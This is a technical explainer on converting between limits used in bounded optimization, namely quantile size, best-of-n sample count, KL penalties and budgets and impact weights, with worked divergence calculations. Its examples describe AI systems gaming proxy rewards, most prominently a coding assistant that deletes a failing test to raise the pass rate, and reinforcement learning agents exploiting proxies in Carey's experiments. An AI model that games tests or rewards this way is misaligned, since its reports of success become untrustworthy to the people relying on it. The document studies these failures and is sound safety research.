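# Converting between quantile size, KL budgets and penalty coefficients

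## The settings to be converted and the quantities that connect them

Limited optimization is a group of methods in artificial intelligence that stop a system short of maximizing its objective. Training or search usually pushes an AI system toward actions or texts that have a high numerical score, called the reward. Under limited optimization, the system still favours high scores, but the designer chooses a number that limits how far the push goes. Depending on the method, this number may be a fraction, a count of samples, a coefficient or a budget. Someone who knows a sensible value for one method may want the corresponding value for another, but it is not obvious that one exists.

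Designers accept the loss in reward because the reward is nearly always a rough proxy for what they want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collects cases where optimizing the proxy produced behavior the designers did not intend. An agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners got its best score by circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

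Those failures were total, but with language models the failure is gradual, so the exact setting matters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and then optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The height of the peak is weak evidence about human judgement, because the gold model only stands in for people, but the shape of the curve has held up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the amount of optimization a proxy can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train it. A designer with ten times the data can therefore loosen the limit only a little.

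There is also a more abstract argument for getting the amount of constraint right. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an idealized agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy. It gives conditions under which the agent produces catastrophic outcomes even though random behaviour would have been safe. Under the same conditions, constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results. The theorem does not provide a value for a practical setting. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the practical worry that adjusting the setting seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden.

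### The methods and their settings

Four of the five methods start from a base distribution D, which assigns a probability to each possible action. D might record how often human demonstrators take each action, or how often an existing language model would write each reply. A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so D is a policy, and language model researchers call it the reference policy.

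A quantilizer ranks the actions in D by reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping the relative frequencies that D gives them. With q = 0.1, it samples from the best tenth. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 paper. *Embedded Agency* compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the draw is fairly safe even if nobody inspects each apple.

Best-of-n draws n outputs independently from D, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest reward. People often use it with language models, partly because it needs no retraining. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* stresses that the method's value depends critically on the quality of the scoring proxy.

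A KL penalty changes the objective, so the system maximizes its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from D. This divergence, defined below, measures how far the new policy has moved from D. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats this maximization as the problem that most methods for adjusting language models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, are meant to solve.

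A KL constraint puts a hard limit on the same measure. The system maximizes expected reward among all policies whose KL divergence from D is at most a budget Δ. Aouad and colleagues state the problem this way.

An impact penalty subtracts λ times a measure of side effects from the reward. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) measures side effects by comparing the world the AI would leave with one in which it was never successfully switched on. The paper also caps the task reward, since otherwise a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty for a large impact. The penalty is defined relative to a state of the world, called the comparison state, instead of a base distribution over actions.

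| Method | Setting | Strictest value | Loosest value | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | quantile size q | q = 1 | q → 0 | none (a fraction) |
| Best-of-n | sample count n | n = 1 | n → ∞ | none (a count) |
| KL penalty | KL coefficient β | β → ∞ | β → 0 | reward per nat |
| KL constraint | KL budget Δ | Δ = 0 | Δ → ∞ | nats |
| Impact penalty | impact weight λ | λ → ∞ | λ = 0 | reward per unit of impact |

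Each of the first four methods gives back D exactly at its strictest value. An infinite impact weight instead selects the action with the smallest measured impact, which may be rare in D or absent from it.

Notation varies between papers, so the same letter can stand for different quantities. Beirami and colleagues use β for the KL coefficient, as this report does. Gao and colleagues use β for a fitted constant that describes how fast the gold score bends downward, and Aouad and colleagues use it for the amount of noise in human preferences. Aouad and colleagues also write K for the KL budget and Δ for the gain in reward. Armstrong and Levinstein write μ for what this report calls λ.

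### Density ratio and KL divergence on four actions

Suppose a coding assistant meets a failing test and can report the bug, patch it, rewrite the whole function, or delete the test. The proxy reward is the share of remaining tests that pass, and it rises in that order from reporting to deletion. Out of every 16 human programmers in the same position, 8 report, 4 patch, 3 rewrite and 1 deletes. Those frequencies are D. Some training then shifts the assistant to a new policy, π, with frequencies of 2, 4, 6 and 4 in 16.

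The density ratio of an action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under D. Deletion has gone from 1 in 16 to 4 in 16, a density ratio of 4. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) takes the logarithm of each density ratio and averages the logarithms, weighting each action by how often the *new* policy takes it:

KL(π ‖ D) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / D(a) ), summed over all actions a.

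| Action | Under D | Under π | Density ratio | Logarithm (base 2) | π × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 8/16 | 2/16 | 1/4 | −2 | −0.250 |
| Patch | 4/16 | 4/16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite | 3/16 | 6/16 | 2 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Delete | 1/16 | 4/16 | 4 | 2 | 0.500 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | | 0.625 |

The KL divergence is 0.625 bits. Bits come from using base-2 logarithms and are convenient for mental arithmetic. For example, a policy that doubles the probability of every action it keeps and drops the rest is exactly one bit from D. Papers on these methods mostly use natural logarithms, which give the divergence in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits and one bit is about 0.693 nats, so the assistant's divergence from D is 0.433 nats.

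The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Averaging over D instead, with the ratios inverted, gives 0.6875 bits. Beirami and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both measure the policy relative to the base, and every KL figure below uses the same order. A policy that gives any probability to an action that D never takes therefore has an infinite density ratio at that action and an infinite KL divergence. Quantilizers and best-of-n cannot produce such a policy, and a KL penalty or budget rules it out. Much of the safety case depends on this exclusion, because Carey shows that a strategy that takes actions D never takes can do unboundedly badly if the proxy's errors are unbounded below.

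The largest density ratio and the KL divergence both describe how far a policy has moved, but policies with the same largest density ratio can have very different KL divergences. Consider two more policies for the assistant, each of which deletes the test 4 times in 16, as before. The first multiplies the human probabilities of reporting, patching and rewriting by 0.8 to make room for the extra deletions, and its KL divergence is only 0.26 bits. The second is a quantilizer with q = 1/4. The best quarter of D consists of the rewrites and the deletions, so the quantilizer rewrites 12 times in 16 and deletes 4 times, both with a density ratio of 4, and its KL divergence is 2 bits. All three policies have a largest density ratio of 4 and the same chance of the bad action, but their KL divergences span a factor of nearly eight.

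The 0.26-bit policy is the most troubling of the three. It has the smallest KL divergence because it only deletes and makes no useful changes. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence, while other changes increase the divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold score.

### The running example

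The worked conversions use a larger case because four actions are too few for realistic figures. Under the base distribution D, rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The quantile size is 0.01, so the quantilizer samples from actions whose reward is at least 2.33σ above the average. Some of the possible actions are harmful, and D picks one of these with probability one in a million.

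The set-up doesn't specify the reward of the harmful actions. If they score below the cut-off, the quantilizer never takes them. The risk is greatest when the proxy rates them so highly that they all fall in the top hundredth. Taylor showed, and Carey restates, that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as D does, so the probability of harm can reach but not exceed one in ten thousand. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm and on how often the system acts.

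The example assumes a normal distribution partly for convenience. Aouad and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that optimizing against a learned reward behaves much like picking from a series of independent normal variables. But they assume that the gold rewards are normal, while the example needs the reward being optimized to be normal. The example also depends on the normal distribution's thin tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examines KL penalties when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Some policies then reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models measured in that work looked light-tailed, which is reassuring for current practice, but heavy tails are common elsewhere, according to its abstract.

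### What a conversion has to hold fixed

We need to know whether q, n, β, Δ and λ are one scale in different notation or different quantities that happen to move together in easy cases. If they are one scale, converting between them is like converting miles to kilometres, which takes one constant. Otherwise it is more like working out how many kilometres a car can travel on a given number of litres of fuel, which depends on the car.

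As the toy policies show, the KL budget that matches a given quantile size depends on which quantity is held fixed, so a conversion has to name that quantity. For a quantile size of 1/4, holding the KL divergence fixed gives a budget of 2 bits. If the worst-case chance of deleting the test is held fixed instead, 2 bits is far too large, because a policy can reach the same chance with 0.26 bits. Holding the expected proxy reward fixed would give a third figure. Most conversions also require knowing how rewards are distributed under D.

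Beirami and colleagues say that methods are customarily compared by plotting reward, or win rate against the base model, as a function of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much optimization has taken place. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, both while the gold score rose and while it fell. The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score in that comparison.

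Aouad and colleagues, by contrast, fit a law of the same form to both best-of-n and policies that solve the KL-penalized problem directly. The two findings are probably compatible, because a training run drifts in directions unrelated to reward, which increases its KL, whereas best-of-n and the direct solution do not. If so, KL can serve as a common measure for idealized methods and still be a misleading measure of an actual training run.

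It is less clear that the impact weight can be converted, because zero KL divergence and zero impact correspond to different behavior. A coding assistant that copies the human programmers exactly has a KL divergence of zero, but each change it makes to the code counts as impact when the comparison state is one in which nobody had switched it on. An assistant that always does nothing has no impact, but its KL divergence from D is infinite because doing nothing was never among the things the programmers did. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* holds that limiting optimization addresses the root of the proxy problem, while impact measures address only one particularly bad symptom. That difference in purpose would not by itself prevent the settings from being converted.

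## From quantile size to density ratio and KL divergence

The quantile size, q, is the easiest setting to convert. If no single reward value has positive probability under the base distribution, q alone determines the largest density ratio, 1/q, and the KL divergence, ln(1/q). The conversion is less straightforward when many actions tie or when one action has a large share of the base probability, and both are common with small action sets and pass/fail rewards.

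### The exact definition

Sampling from "the top hundredth" is ambiguous if the action at the edge has too much probability to fit inside the hundredth. The definition therefore needs a rule for admitting part of an action. Write r(a) for the reward of action a, and let the threshold t be the lowest reward for which the actions scoring strictly above it have a total base probability of at most q. For q below 1, the quantilizer is the policy

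π(a) = D(a)/q if r(a) > t,

π(a) = w · D(a)/q if r(a) = t,

π(a) = 0 if r(a) < t.

The weight w is the fraction of the threshold group that still fits:

w = (q − P(r > t)) / P(r = t), with both probabilities taken under D.

It lies between 0 and 1 and makes the probabilities sum to 1. With continuous rewards, the threshold group has probability zero, so we can ignore the middle line. At q = 1, the quantilizer is D itself.

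In the coding assistant example, q = 1/8, so the quantilizer keeps 2/16 of the base probability. Deleting the test scores highest and takes up 1/16, which leaves 1/16 for the rewrites. The rewrites have a base probability of 3/16, so their weight is w = 1/3. After division by q, the assistant deletes the test half the time and rewrites half the time.

Carey's definition of the quantilizer ranks the actions and breaks ties arbitrarily, so only one action can receive a partial weight. The version above instead shares the partial weight among all tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Both versions have the same expected reward, but their KL divergences can be very different.

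A similar-sounding rule samples from D among the actions whose reward is within, say, 10% of the best available. This is also a quantilizer, but its q is whatever total probability D gives those actions. The designer has to estimate that probability to know how strict the limit is.

### The cap on density ratios and on expected cost

Dividing each line of the definition by D(a) gives a density ratio of 1/q, w/q or 0. Since w is at most 1, the ratio never exceeds 1/q.

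The cap on expected cost follows in one line. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the amount by which an action leaves things worse than doing nothing would, with improvements counted as zero. Then

E_π[c] = Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c] / q.

The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know the cost function. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, which has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, which has at most 100 times.

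If a harmful action has a cost of 1 and any other action has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of harm, and the bound gives the running example's limit of one in ten thousand. The actual probability can be much lower. If the proxy reward is unrelated to harmfulness, harmful actions are as common in the top hundredth as they are overall, and the probability stays at one in a million. But a designer who doesn't know how the proxy ranks harmful actions has to plan for a probability of one in ten thousand on every choice.

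The bound also shows why prompting a language model offers little protection of this kind. Restricting a distribution over texts to those that begin with a given prompt divides the probability of each remaining text by the prompt's probability. Carey made this point in a later forum note, describing such models as quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the chance that a human would write the prompt. If that chance is one in a billion, the bound on the probability of harm in the running example is one in a million times a billion, or 1,000, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

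### KL divergence and Rényi divergence

With continuous rewards, every action the quantilizer can take has a density ratio of exactly 1/q. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio under π, and the average of a constant is the constant:

KL(π ‖ D) = ln(1/q).

For q = 0.01 this is 4.61 nats, or 6.64 bits. Halving q adds one bit.

The Rényi divergences are a family of measures that includes KL. Each has an order α, and a higher order gives more weight to large density ratios. For positive α other than 1, the definition is

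R_α(π ‖ D) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_D[ρ^α], where ρ(a) = π(a)/D(a) is the density ratio.

As α approaches 1 the formula approaches KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For the quantilizer, ρ equals 1/q on a set of base probability q and 0 elsewhere. Therefore E_D[ρ^α] = q · q^(−α) = q^(1−α), and

R_α = ((1 − α)/(α − 1)) · ln q = ln(1/q).

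The order cancels for a quantilizer with continuous rewards, so it doesn't matter which Rényi divergence a designer uses to set the budget. Most other policies have a typical density ratio well below their largest one, so their Rényi divergences grow with the order.

Any policy with density ratios of at most 1/q has a KL divergence of at most ln(1/q), because an average logarithm can't exceed the largest logarithm. The quantilizer reaches this maximum. The converse is false, so a KL budget of 4.61 nats (about ln 100) does not by itself keep density ratios below 100.

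Lumps of probability lower the KL divergence. Let s be the share of the quantilizer's choices that come from the threshold group. Those actions have a density ratio of w/q instead of 1/q, so

KL(π ‖ D) = ln(1/q) − s · ln(1/w).

With four actions the correction is large, as the coding assistant shows. All divergences in the table are in bits.

| q | What the assistant does | Largest density ratio | KL | Rényi, order 2 | log2(1/q) |
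|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | patches 1/2, rewrites 3/8, deletes 1/8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | rewrites 3/4, deletes 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/8 | rewrites 1/2, deletes 1/2 | 8 | 2.21 | 2.42 | 3 |
| 1/16 | always deletes | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | always deletes | 16 | 4 | 4 | 6.64 |

At q = 1/8, the quantilizer admits only some of the rewrites, and the different orders no longer agree. Lowering q below 1/16 has no effect, because the assistant already deletes the test every time and cannot move further without leaving D. A designer who measured 4 bits could not tell whether q was 1/16 or any smaller value.

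How ties are handled matters most when rewards are pass/fail. Suppose a language model's outputs pass a test 30% of the time and q is 0.01. Sharing the weight among all passing outputs gives a density ratio of 3.3 and a KL divergence of 1.20 nats. Breaking ties arbitrarily keeps only a thirtieth of the passing outputs, measured by base probability, and gives a density ratio of 100 and a KL divergence of 4.61 nats. The pass rate is 100% in both cases, so the extra divergence does not improve it.

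The correction is usually negligible for realistic action spaces with finely graded rewards. If the threshold group has base probability p, the share s equals wp/q, and the correction is (p/q) · w ln(1/w). Since w ln(1/w) is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, ignoring the correction when q = 0.01 and p = 0.001 overstates the KL divergence by at most 0.04 nats.

### Why no other policy does better under the same cap

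If the only constraint is that no density ratio may exceed 1/q, the quantilizer maximizes expected reward. An exchange argument proves this. Suppose a policy obeys the cap but gives some probability to one action while a higher-reward action is still below its cap. Moving probability from the first action to the second, until the first has none left or the second reaches its cap, raises expected reward and still obeys the cap. When no such move remains, every action above some reward threshold is at its cap and every action below it has probability zero. That policy is the quantilizer, apart from how it treats ties.

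The trained coding assistant from earlier, whose largest density ratio was 4, illustrates this exchange. Under a cap of 4, rewriting can increase from 6 to 12 times in 16. Replacing the 2 reports and 4 patches with rewriting reaches that limit and gives the quantilizer with q = 1/4. The probability of deletion stays the same, but the KL divergence rises from 0.625 bits to 2 bits. So the quantilizer is the best policy for a given largest density ratio, but a different policy is best when KL is held fixed.

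Capping density ratios at 1/q is equivalent to a more natural requirement, that expected cost be at most 1/q times its base value for *every* non-negative cost function. The earlier one-line proof shows that the cap implies this cost bound. Conversely, for any action with positive base probability, applying the bound to a cost function that puts all the cost on that action forces its density ratio to be at most 1/q.

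The equivalence helps answer a 2023 question on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page: why not also cut off the upper end of the distribution, where the proxy is most likely to be wrong? Sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles has the same density-ratio cap of 10 as sampling from the top tenth, so it has the same bound on harm but yields less reward. The cut only makes sense if the designer has a particular reason to think that the harmful actions score highest. That may well be true of a proxy under heavy optimization, but the quantilizer's guarantee is designed for someone who lacks that information.

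### When the guarantee holds

Taylor's paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, is in the proceedings of AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. Carey restates its two main theorems in a form that makes the assumptions easier to see. True performance is the sum of the proxy reward r(a) and an implicit reward I(a), which stands for everything the designer cares about but left out. The designer doesn't know I, only that the demonstrations are adequate, meaning that the average of I under D is at least −k. This assumes that a teacher may forget to mention a mistake but doesn't often make it.

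Taylor's guarantee applies when the implicit reward is never positive, so the proxy can overrate an action but not underrate it. The omitted part is then a non-negative cost with an average of at most k under D, and the quantilizer's expected performance is at least

E_π[r] − k/q.

Her optimality theorem shows that no other policy has a better guarantee, provided the designer picks the best q. Suppose a policy's largest density ratio is 1/q and the whole implicit loss falls on the action with that ratio. The average loss is then k under D and k/q under the policy, which equals the quantilizer's worst case. By the exchange argument, the policy's proxy reward can't be higher than the quantilizer's.

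No guarantee is possible if a policy takes actions outside D. Carey concludes that when the actions form a continuum, an agent that picks the one action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations has no lower bound on its performance, however much weight it puts on imitation. D gives each individual action probability zero, so the agent has to randomize to keep the bound.

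We can also use the guarantee to choose q. In the running example, the average reward in the top hundredth is 2.67σ above the base average. Measured from the base average, a 0.01-quantilizer therefore guarantees 2.67σ − 100k, while copying D guarantees −k. The quantilizer has the better guarantee if k is below 0.027σ. If the harmful actions account for all of k, each can do up to about 27,000σ of harm before copying D has the better guarantee.

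Beating imitation is a low bar, though, and another q might give a still better guarantee. Differentiating the guarantee with respect to q shows that it peaks where

k = q · (average reward of the selected actions − t).

At q = 0.01 the right-hand side is 0.01 × (2.67σ − 2.33σ), or about 0.0034σ. A quantile size of 0.01 is best when a harmful action does about 3,400σ of damage. If the damage is ten times as large, the best q rises to about 0.08. These figures depend on the normal distribution and on a pessimistic assumption about where the harm lies, but they tie q to a quantity that a designer can at least argue about.

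Carey then relaxes the assumption that the implicit reward is never positive. Suppose that it can be positive but never exceeds some c. The difference c − I(a) is then a non-negative cost with an average of at most c + k under D, so the cost bound applies to it. Rearranging gives

E_π[I] ≥ −k/q − c · (1/q − 1).

At q = 0.01 the worst-case loss is 100k + 99c, so a small hidden benefit in ordinary actions can weaken the guarantee almost as much as a small hidden harm. Suppose half of the base distribution has an implicit reward of +1 and the other half −1. The average is zero, so k = 0 and the demonstrations look adequate. If the harmful half has the higher proxy reward, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 keeps only that half and loses 1 on every choice. MIRI notes the same weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

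With other assumptions about the implicit reward, quantilization loses its advantage.

| Implicit reward | Best guarantee | Worst case for a quantilizer with q below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | a quantilizer, with q depending on k, c and the rewards | k/q + c(1/q − 1) lost |
| At least −c, no upper limit | full optimization or copying D, whichever is better | the full c lost on every choice |
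| No limit either way | copying D | no lower bound |

In the middle row, losses can't exceed c. The worst implicit reward for a quantilizer is then −c on every action it keeps, with enough hidden benefit among the discarded actions to bring the average under D back up to −k. The quantilizer therefore loses c whichever action it picks. A full optimizer also loses at most c but earns more proxy reward, so its guarantee is at least as good. As worded, Carey's theorem for this case places every strategy's guarantee below that of both optimization and imitation. The proof supports only the claim that no strategy beats the better of the two, which is enough for the conclusion.

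Deciding which row fits a real system requires judgement about the task. An upper limit on the implicit reward seems reasonable for a narrow job such as fixing a failing test, where the main worry is that the proxy overrates a bad fix. The limit is much harder to defend for an agent with broad effects on the world, because some ordinary human actions have large benefits that nobody thought to write down.

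### Carey's experiments

Carey tested the idea on three modified control tasks and games, in which the agent was given a proxy reward that differed from its true performance. In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley, the true score penalized every time step before the finish, but the agent was rewarded for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but it was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the agent's reward was the game score, while the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey compared quantilizers trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations with a system trained on all demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the proxy reward.

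The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car sat on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball agent bounced the ball between the bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers had better true performance in each task.

The results were much weaker against plain imitation. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers with larger q barely improved on it. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. The results also conflict with the theory, because Video Pinball, where imitation did better, was the only task in which the implicit reward had an upper limit and the guarantee applied.

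I would not read this as a refutation of the theorems, because the trained systems were only approximate quantilizers.

The guarantee covers the exact policy π, but Carey had only samples from D and trained networks to imitate the best of them. Video Pinball had 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% is about four games. A network trained on so few can easily take actions that no human demonstrator took, so its density ratio is no longer guaranteed to stay below 1/q.

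The experiments date from 2019 and used small networks. Later work has mostly limited selection in other ways. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It draws one of 75 candidates at random, favouring high scores, instead of always taking the top scorer. No single strength of preference for high scores was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper reports a modest benefit.

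### Whether a quantilizer is an optimizer with few bits of output

The 6.64 bits can also be read as a limit on an optimizer's output. "Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output", a 2021 LessWrong post by itaibn0, claims that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in log2(1/q) bits, give or take a constant number of bits. The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and was not satisfied with that approach.

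One half of the argument holds for any base distribution. If the optimizer and the machine carrying out its instructions can both read the same long, fixed list of random draws from D, the optimizer only has to send the position of a good draw. A draw from the top hundredth turns up after 100 tries on average, and a list of about 460 contains one with 99% probability. A position in a list of 460 takes 8.8 bits, so the overhead is a little over 2 bits. Data compression uses a similar idea. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) describes a sampler that takes a base distribution and a cap on the density ratio, and returns a draw from the target distribution together with an index for it.

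To show the other half, that a quantilizer does as well as an optimizer with n bits, the post assumes that any strategy describable in n bits has a probability of roughly 2^(−n) or more under D. This is plausible if D consists of random computer programs, but it fails if D imitates people, because a short program may describe something that no person would do.

A reply to the post illustrates the difference with a robot that makes coffee. Under random motor commands, nearly every action is a useless twitch, so q would have to be astronomically small for the robot to achieve anything. If D instead imitates people steering the robot by joystick, and they succeed half the time, a quantile size of 25% is enough. According to the reply, this is technically equivalent to a superintelligence that can output only 2 bits, but those bits serve as the random seed for an imitated human and can't spell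 out an action of the AI's own. The equivalence therefore holds when the bits select among draws from D, and the post's objection to restricted output channels doesn't apply there.

Even then, the constant in "up to a constant" can matter for safety. The equivalence concerns reward, and each extra bit doubles the potential density ratio. An optimizer that picks the best of 460 draws can make a harmful action up to 460 times as likely as D does, compared with 100 times for the quantilizer. A constant of 10 bits would seem negligible in a theorem about performance, but it would loosen the bound on harm by a factor of about 1,000.

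Adam Jermyn (2022) argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizing a generative model takes a lot of compute and adds few bits of optimization, so a bigger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive. The arithmetic supports the first part. If the quantilizer draws from D until a sample passes the threshold, 6.64 bits take 100 draws on average and 20 bits take about a million. One reply in the same discussion is that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer. They are meant to be safer than systems that search for actions directly, and this advantage exists only if D is safe and the task doesn't require very strict filtering.

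## From number of samples to KL divergence in best-of-n

A quantilizer that draws from D until a sample passes its threshold needs a number of draws that isn't known in advance. Best-of-n fixes the number of draws at n and returns the highest-scoring one. If rewards are continuous, its largest density ratio relative to D is n, and its KL divergence from D is ln(n) − (n−1)/n. In general, this KL formula is only an upper bound, though for several years papers quoted it as if it held in every case. The bound can be far too high when a few outputs carry much of the base probability.

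### The density ratio at each rank

Let the rank u of an action be the probability that a random draw from D scores no higher than that action. The median action has rank 0.5. If rewards are continuous, the ranks of draws from D are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the rewards.

The best of n independent draws has a rank of at most u only if all n draws do, and the probability of that is u^n. Differentiating gives the density of best-of-n at rank u. The density under D is 1 at every rank, so the same expression is the density ratio:

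ρ(u) = n · u^(n−1).

The ratio peaks at n for the best action and falls quickly for lower-ranked ones. With n = 100, it is 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.003 at the 90th. Only actions in roughly the top 4.5% become more likely than they were under D. Unlike a quantilizer, best-of-n never rules out an action completely, but the median action has a ratio of about 10^(−28), which is effectively zero.

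The cap of n can also be explained without calculus. Best-of-n can return a harmful action only if at least one of its draws is harmful, and n draws are at most n times as likely as a single draw to include a harmful action. In the running example, best-of-100 therefore has at most a one in ten thousand chance of harm.

### The divergences

To get the KL divergence, average the logarithm of the ratio under the new policy:

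KL(π ‖ D) = ln n + (n−1) · E_π[ln u].

Under best-of-n, u^n is uniform between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of such a variable averages −1. So ln u averages −1/n, and

KL(π ‖ D) = ln n − (n−1)/n.

The Rényi divergences need the average of ρ^α under D, which is n^α · ∫ u^(α(n−1)) du = n^α / (α(n−1) + 1). Hence

R_α = (1/(α−1)) · ln( n^α / (α(n−1) + 1) ).

The chi-squared divergence is the average of (ρ − 1)² under D. It equals the average of ρ² minus 1, or n²/(2n−1) − 1, which simplifies to (n−1)²/(2n−1).

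*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists these formulas with several others and proves that each is an upper bound when rewards are not continuous. KL and Rényi divergences in the table are in nats.

| Measure | Formula | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | n | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1000 |
| KL, policy relative to base | ln n − (n−1)/n | 0.19 | 1.40 | 3.62 | 5.91 |
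| Rényi, order 2 | ln(n²/(2n−1)) | 0.29 | 1.66 | 3.92 | 6.22 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 0.33 | 4.26 | 49.3 | 499 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) · (n−1)/n | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.945 | 0.992 |
| Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)²/(n+1) | 0.11 | 0.85 | 1.60 | 1.87 |
| KL, base relative to policy | n − 1 − ln n | 0.31 | 6.70 | 94.4 | 992 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of actions. It can't exceed 1, and the Hellinger measure can't exceed 2, so neither distinguishes large sample counts from each other very well.

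For large n, the KL divergence is about one nat below the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Unlike a quantilizer's, the Rényi divergences of best-of-100 from D rise with the order, from 3.62 nats for KL towards 4.61, so a budget has to be stated for a particular divergence. Swapping the two policies changes the KL divergence even more, from 3.62 nats in this reference's convention to 94, because best-of-100 almost never does what D does most of the time.

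### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues trace the KL formula through a series of papers that gave it as an equality, including the one by Gao and colleagues. They then disprove the equality with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. The exact divergence is therefore

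KL(π ‖ D) = ln 2 − h(1/2^n),

where h(x) = −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x) is the entropy of a biased coin. Since h is never negative, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. Once the policy always returns the better output, it has doubled that output's probability, and further draws have nothing left to change. The formula keeps growing anyway.

| n | Exact KL (nats) | Estimate, explained below | ln n − (n−1)/n |
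|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.179 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 0.687 | 1.403 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 3.615 |
| 1000 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 5.909 |

For any finite set of outputs with distinct rewards, best-of-n returns a given output with probability exactly F^n − G^n, where F is the base probability of scoring no higher than that output and G is the base probability of scoring lower. The coding assistant's four actions have F equal to 8/16, 12/16, 15/16 and 1. Best-of-4 therefore deletes the test with probability 1 − (15/16)^4, or 23%, and its KL divergence is 0.83 bits, while the formula gives 0.92. With n = 100, the assistant deletes the test 99.8% of the time, and the true divergence is 3.98 bits, while the formula gives 5.22. As n grows, the true divergence approaches 4 bits, the value for an assistant that always deletes the test.

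Mroueh's proof shows why the KL divergence can be less than ln n − (n−1)/n. An increasing function can turn an exponential random variable with mean 1 into a variable with the same distribution as the reward under D. Increasing functions preserve order, so the same function turns the largest of n such exponential variables into the best-of-n reward. By the data processing inequality, passing two random variables through the same function can't increase the KL divergence between them. The divergence between the largest of n exponentials and a single one is exactly ln n − (n−1)/n, so the divergence between the rewards is at most that. In the two-output model, the divergence is smaller because the function sends the lower half of the exponential distribution to 0 and the upper half to 1, which discards all information about where in each half a value fell.

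Equality holds when the function loses no information. Mroueh gives three sufficient conditions: the space of outputs is infinite, different outputs have different rewards, and the reward's cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. These are stronger than necessary, because the derivation from ranks requires only that no single reward value has positive probability under D.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) reflects the correction, citing the formula as an inequality when it compares best-of-n with the solution to a KL-penalized problem.

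### When the formula is close enough

A language model's outputs are finite in number, so strictly speaking the formula is never exact for one. The error depends on how often the n draws repeat each other. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most

2n(n−1) · Σ D(y)², summed over all outputs y.

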